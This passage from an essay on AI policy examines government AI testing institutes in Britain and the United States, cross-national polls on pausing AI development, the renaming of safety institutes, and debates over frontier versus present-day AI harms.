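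The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, came out in July, after the reported order to stop publishing. This suggests a pattern in what Americans were still allowed to see. The joint report didn't name the American models that did much better. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing, arguing that its work helped businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" and that open findings help researchers everywhere. The second reason applies equally to reports on American models.

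All this testing may have done little to change minds in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, argues that people keep describing China as catching up although evaluations consistently show it behind. Nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She blames anxiety, which she says leads people to favour evidence that confirms it. But a country can be behind and still be catching up, and AISI's finding that the gap for open-weight models is narrowing supports the people she criticises, at least on cyberattacks.

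### A test across six countries

If national leaders strongly influenced what people think about AI, opinion should differ between countries whose leaders take different positions. A poll by Public First for Politico allows a rough check. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the firm questioned over 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between pausing AI development because AI is already good enough and continuing to develop more powerful systems for their benefits.

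Support for a pause ranged only from 45.1% to 50.8% across countries, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* puts support for a pause highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. The margin of error was 2.2 points per country, so the difference between those two is probably real, but the difference between Britain and the United States, where 48% wanted a pause, could easily be chance.

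In every country surveyed, more than half of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. People whose president had called such fears a hoax were about as worried as people elsewhere. This counts against the idea that governments decide how worried people are.

But the poll can't show that governments have no influence. People in all six countries had just heard the same warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei, which could have raised concern everywhere and hidden national differences. Many respondents also hadn't seen Trump's best-known posts, which appeared on the second of the three days of interviews, and Burnham's warning came eleven weeks later.

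Similar levels of support for a pause can also have different causes. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of about 11% in the other five countries, yet Americans were no more supportive of a pause. This could be because Trump's opposition reduced support or because Americans expect more benefit from AI, and the poll is consistent with either explanation.

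#### Voters who disagree with their president

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), from a conservative outlet, breaks down the American answers by how people voted in the 2024 presidential election.

| Answer | All adults | Voters on the right | Voters on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| There is a significant risk of this | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| There is a moderate risk of this | 26% | 27% | 29% |
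| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

Slightly more of Trump's voters wanted to pause than to continue, so many of them were not taking this view from him. They were closer to him on international competition. Nearly half said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that meant taking risks. In several of the six countries, most people said they could accept falling behind for the sake of safety.

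The 14-point gap between right and left on a pause could reflect cues from political leaders, since Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence that month and Trump had rejected the idea. The gap could also predate both men's statements, and we can't tell without responses to the same question from August.

By October, most Americans had not adopted the president's view. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, which was Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. People in both parties were concerned about the pace, and 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling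 AI. People who distrust him may even take a danger seriously because he calls it a hoax.

These answers don't show majority support for stopping AI. "Too fast" is a milder judgement than "pause", and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Public First could run a better test by asking its question again now that Burnham and Trump clearly disagree. If support for a pause rose from 51% to 57% in Britain and stayed at 48% in the United States, the six-point difference between the two changes would exceed the margin of error of about 4.4 points for four samples of this size. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions could also explain that difference.

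### Governments that promote what they assess

Governments were telling people what to expect from AI long before they began to test it. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compares the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments present AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, then promise that national leadership can turn it to the country's advantage. They describe very different futures, but none treats doing without AI as a serious option.

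An official risk assessment can also assume that AI is inevitable and still frighten people. Polling suggests that the public has not fully accepted this assumption. After years of strategies that make it, about half the people in the six countries Public First surveyed still wanted a pause, though some of them may think AI is inevitable and dislike it anyway.

Governments also have economic and political reasons to prefer good news about AI. Stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), and AI was already a political liability for Trump before the midterm elections. Besides testing models, CAISI must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international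 standards, according to NIST. These duties could make it less willing to publish a finding that gave foreign regulators a reason to act.

Britain has a milder version of the same conflict. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses AISI, is also responsible for getting businesses and public services to use more AI. In January 2025 it published a plan for this by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. Before the BSE crisis, the ministry that looked after farmers also told the public that beef was safe, and Britain later made a separate agency responsible for food safety.

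The conflict weakens the department's reassurances more than its warnings, and makes the directors' November letter somewhat more credible. People who promote AI can also have an honest interest in good tests, because a serious accident would put the public off AI for years.

#### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute was testing, to explore using the company's AI in public services.

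The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later. Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the centre's main role stayed more or less the same. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) found it still testing models the following May, although people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. Names are better evidence of what ministers want the public to associate with the work than of what testers do.

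### Do official warnings about the frontier crowd out present harms?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, criticised the 2023 Bletchley summit for focusing on speculative future dangers at the expense of harm AI was already doing. More than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity. The argument is also about power, because a government can discuss future catastrophe without admitting fault, while present harms may involve its own conduct, such as a ministry's use of an algorithm to choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud.

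Defenders of the summit answer that regulators already covered present harms. Britain has separate bodies for data protection, equality and online safety, but no public body was responsible for testing whether a new model could help someone make a weapon until the government set up its own testers in 2023. Some of the work also helps with both kinds of harm, since the safeguards that stop a model from explaining how to make anthrax use much the same methods as those that stop it from producing images of child abuse.

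Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about catastrophe make readers worry less about present harms, but their experiments can't show how ministers divide money, staff and parliamentary time. British law gives the critics little support on that point. Parliament has since made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, while the country still has no legislation on frontier AI, which is the reverse of what one would expect if talk of catastrophe had taken over the government's agenda.

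The critics have a better case about the testers themselves. AISI said it would not focus on bias, and the priority risks listed by CAISI, the American centre, include cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Someone whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a loan will learn nothing useful from either body. Yet CAISI did measure slanted answers when it tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's key findings include no matching count for misleading claims by the American government.
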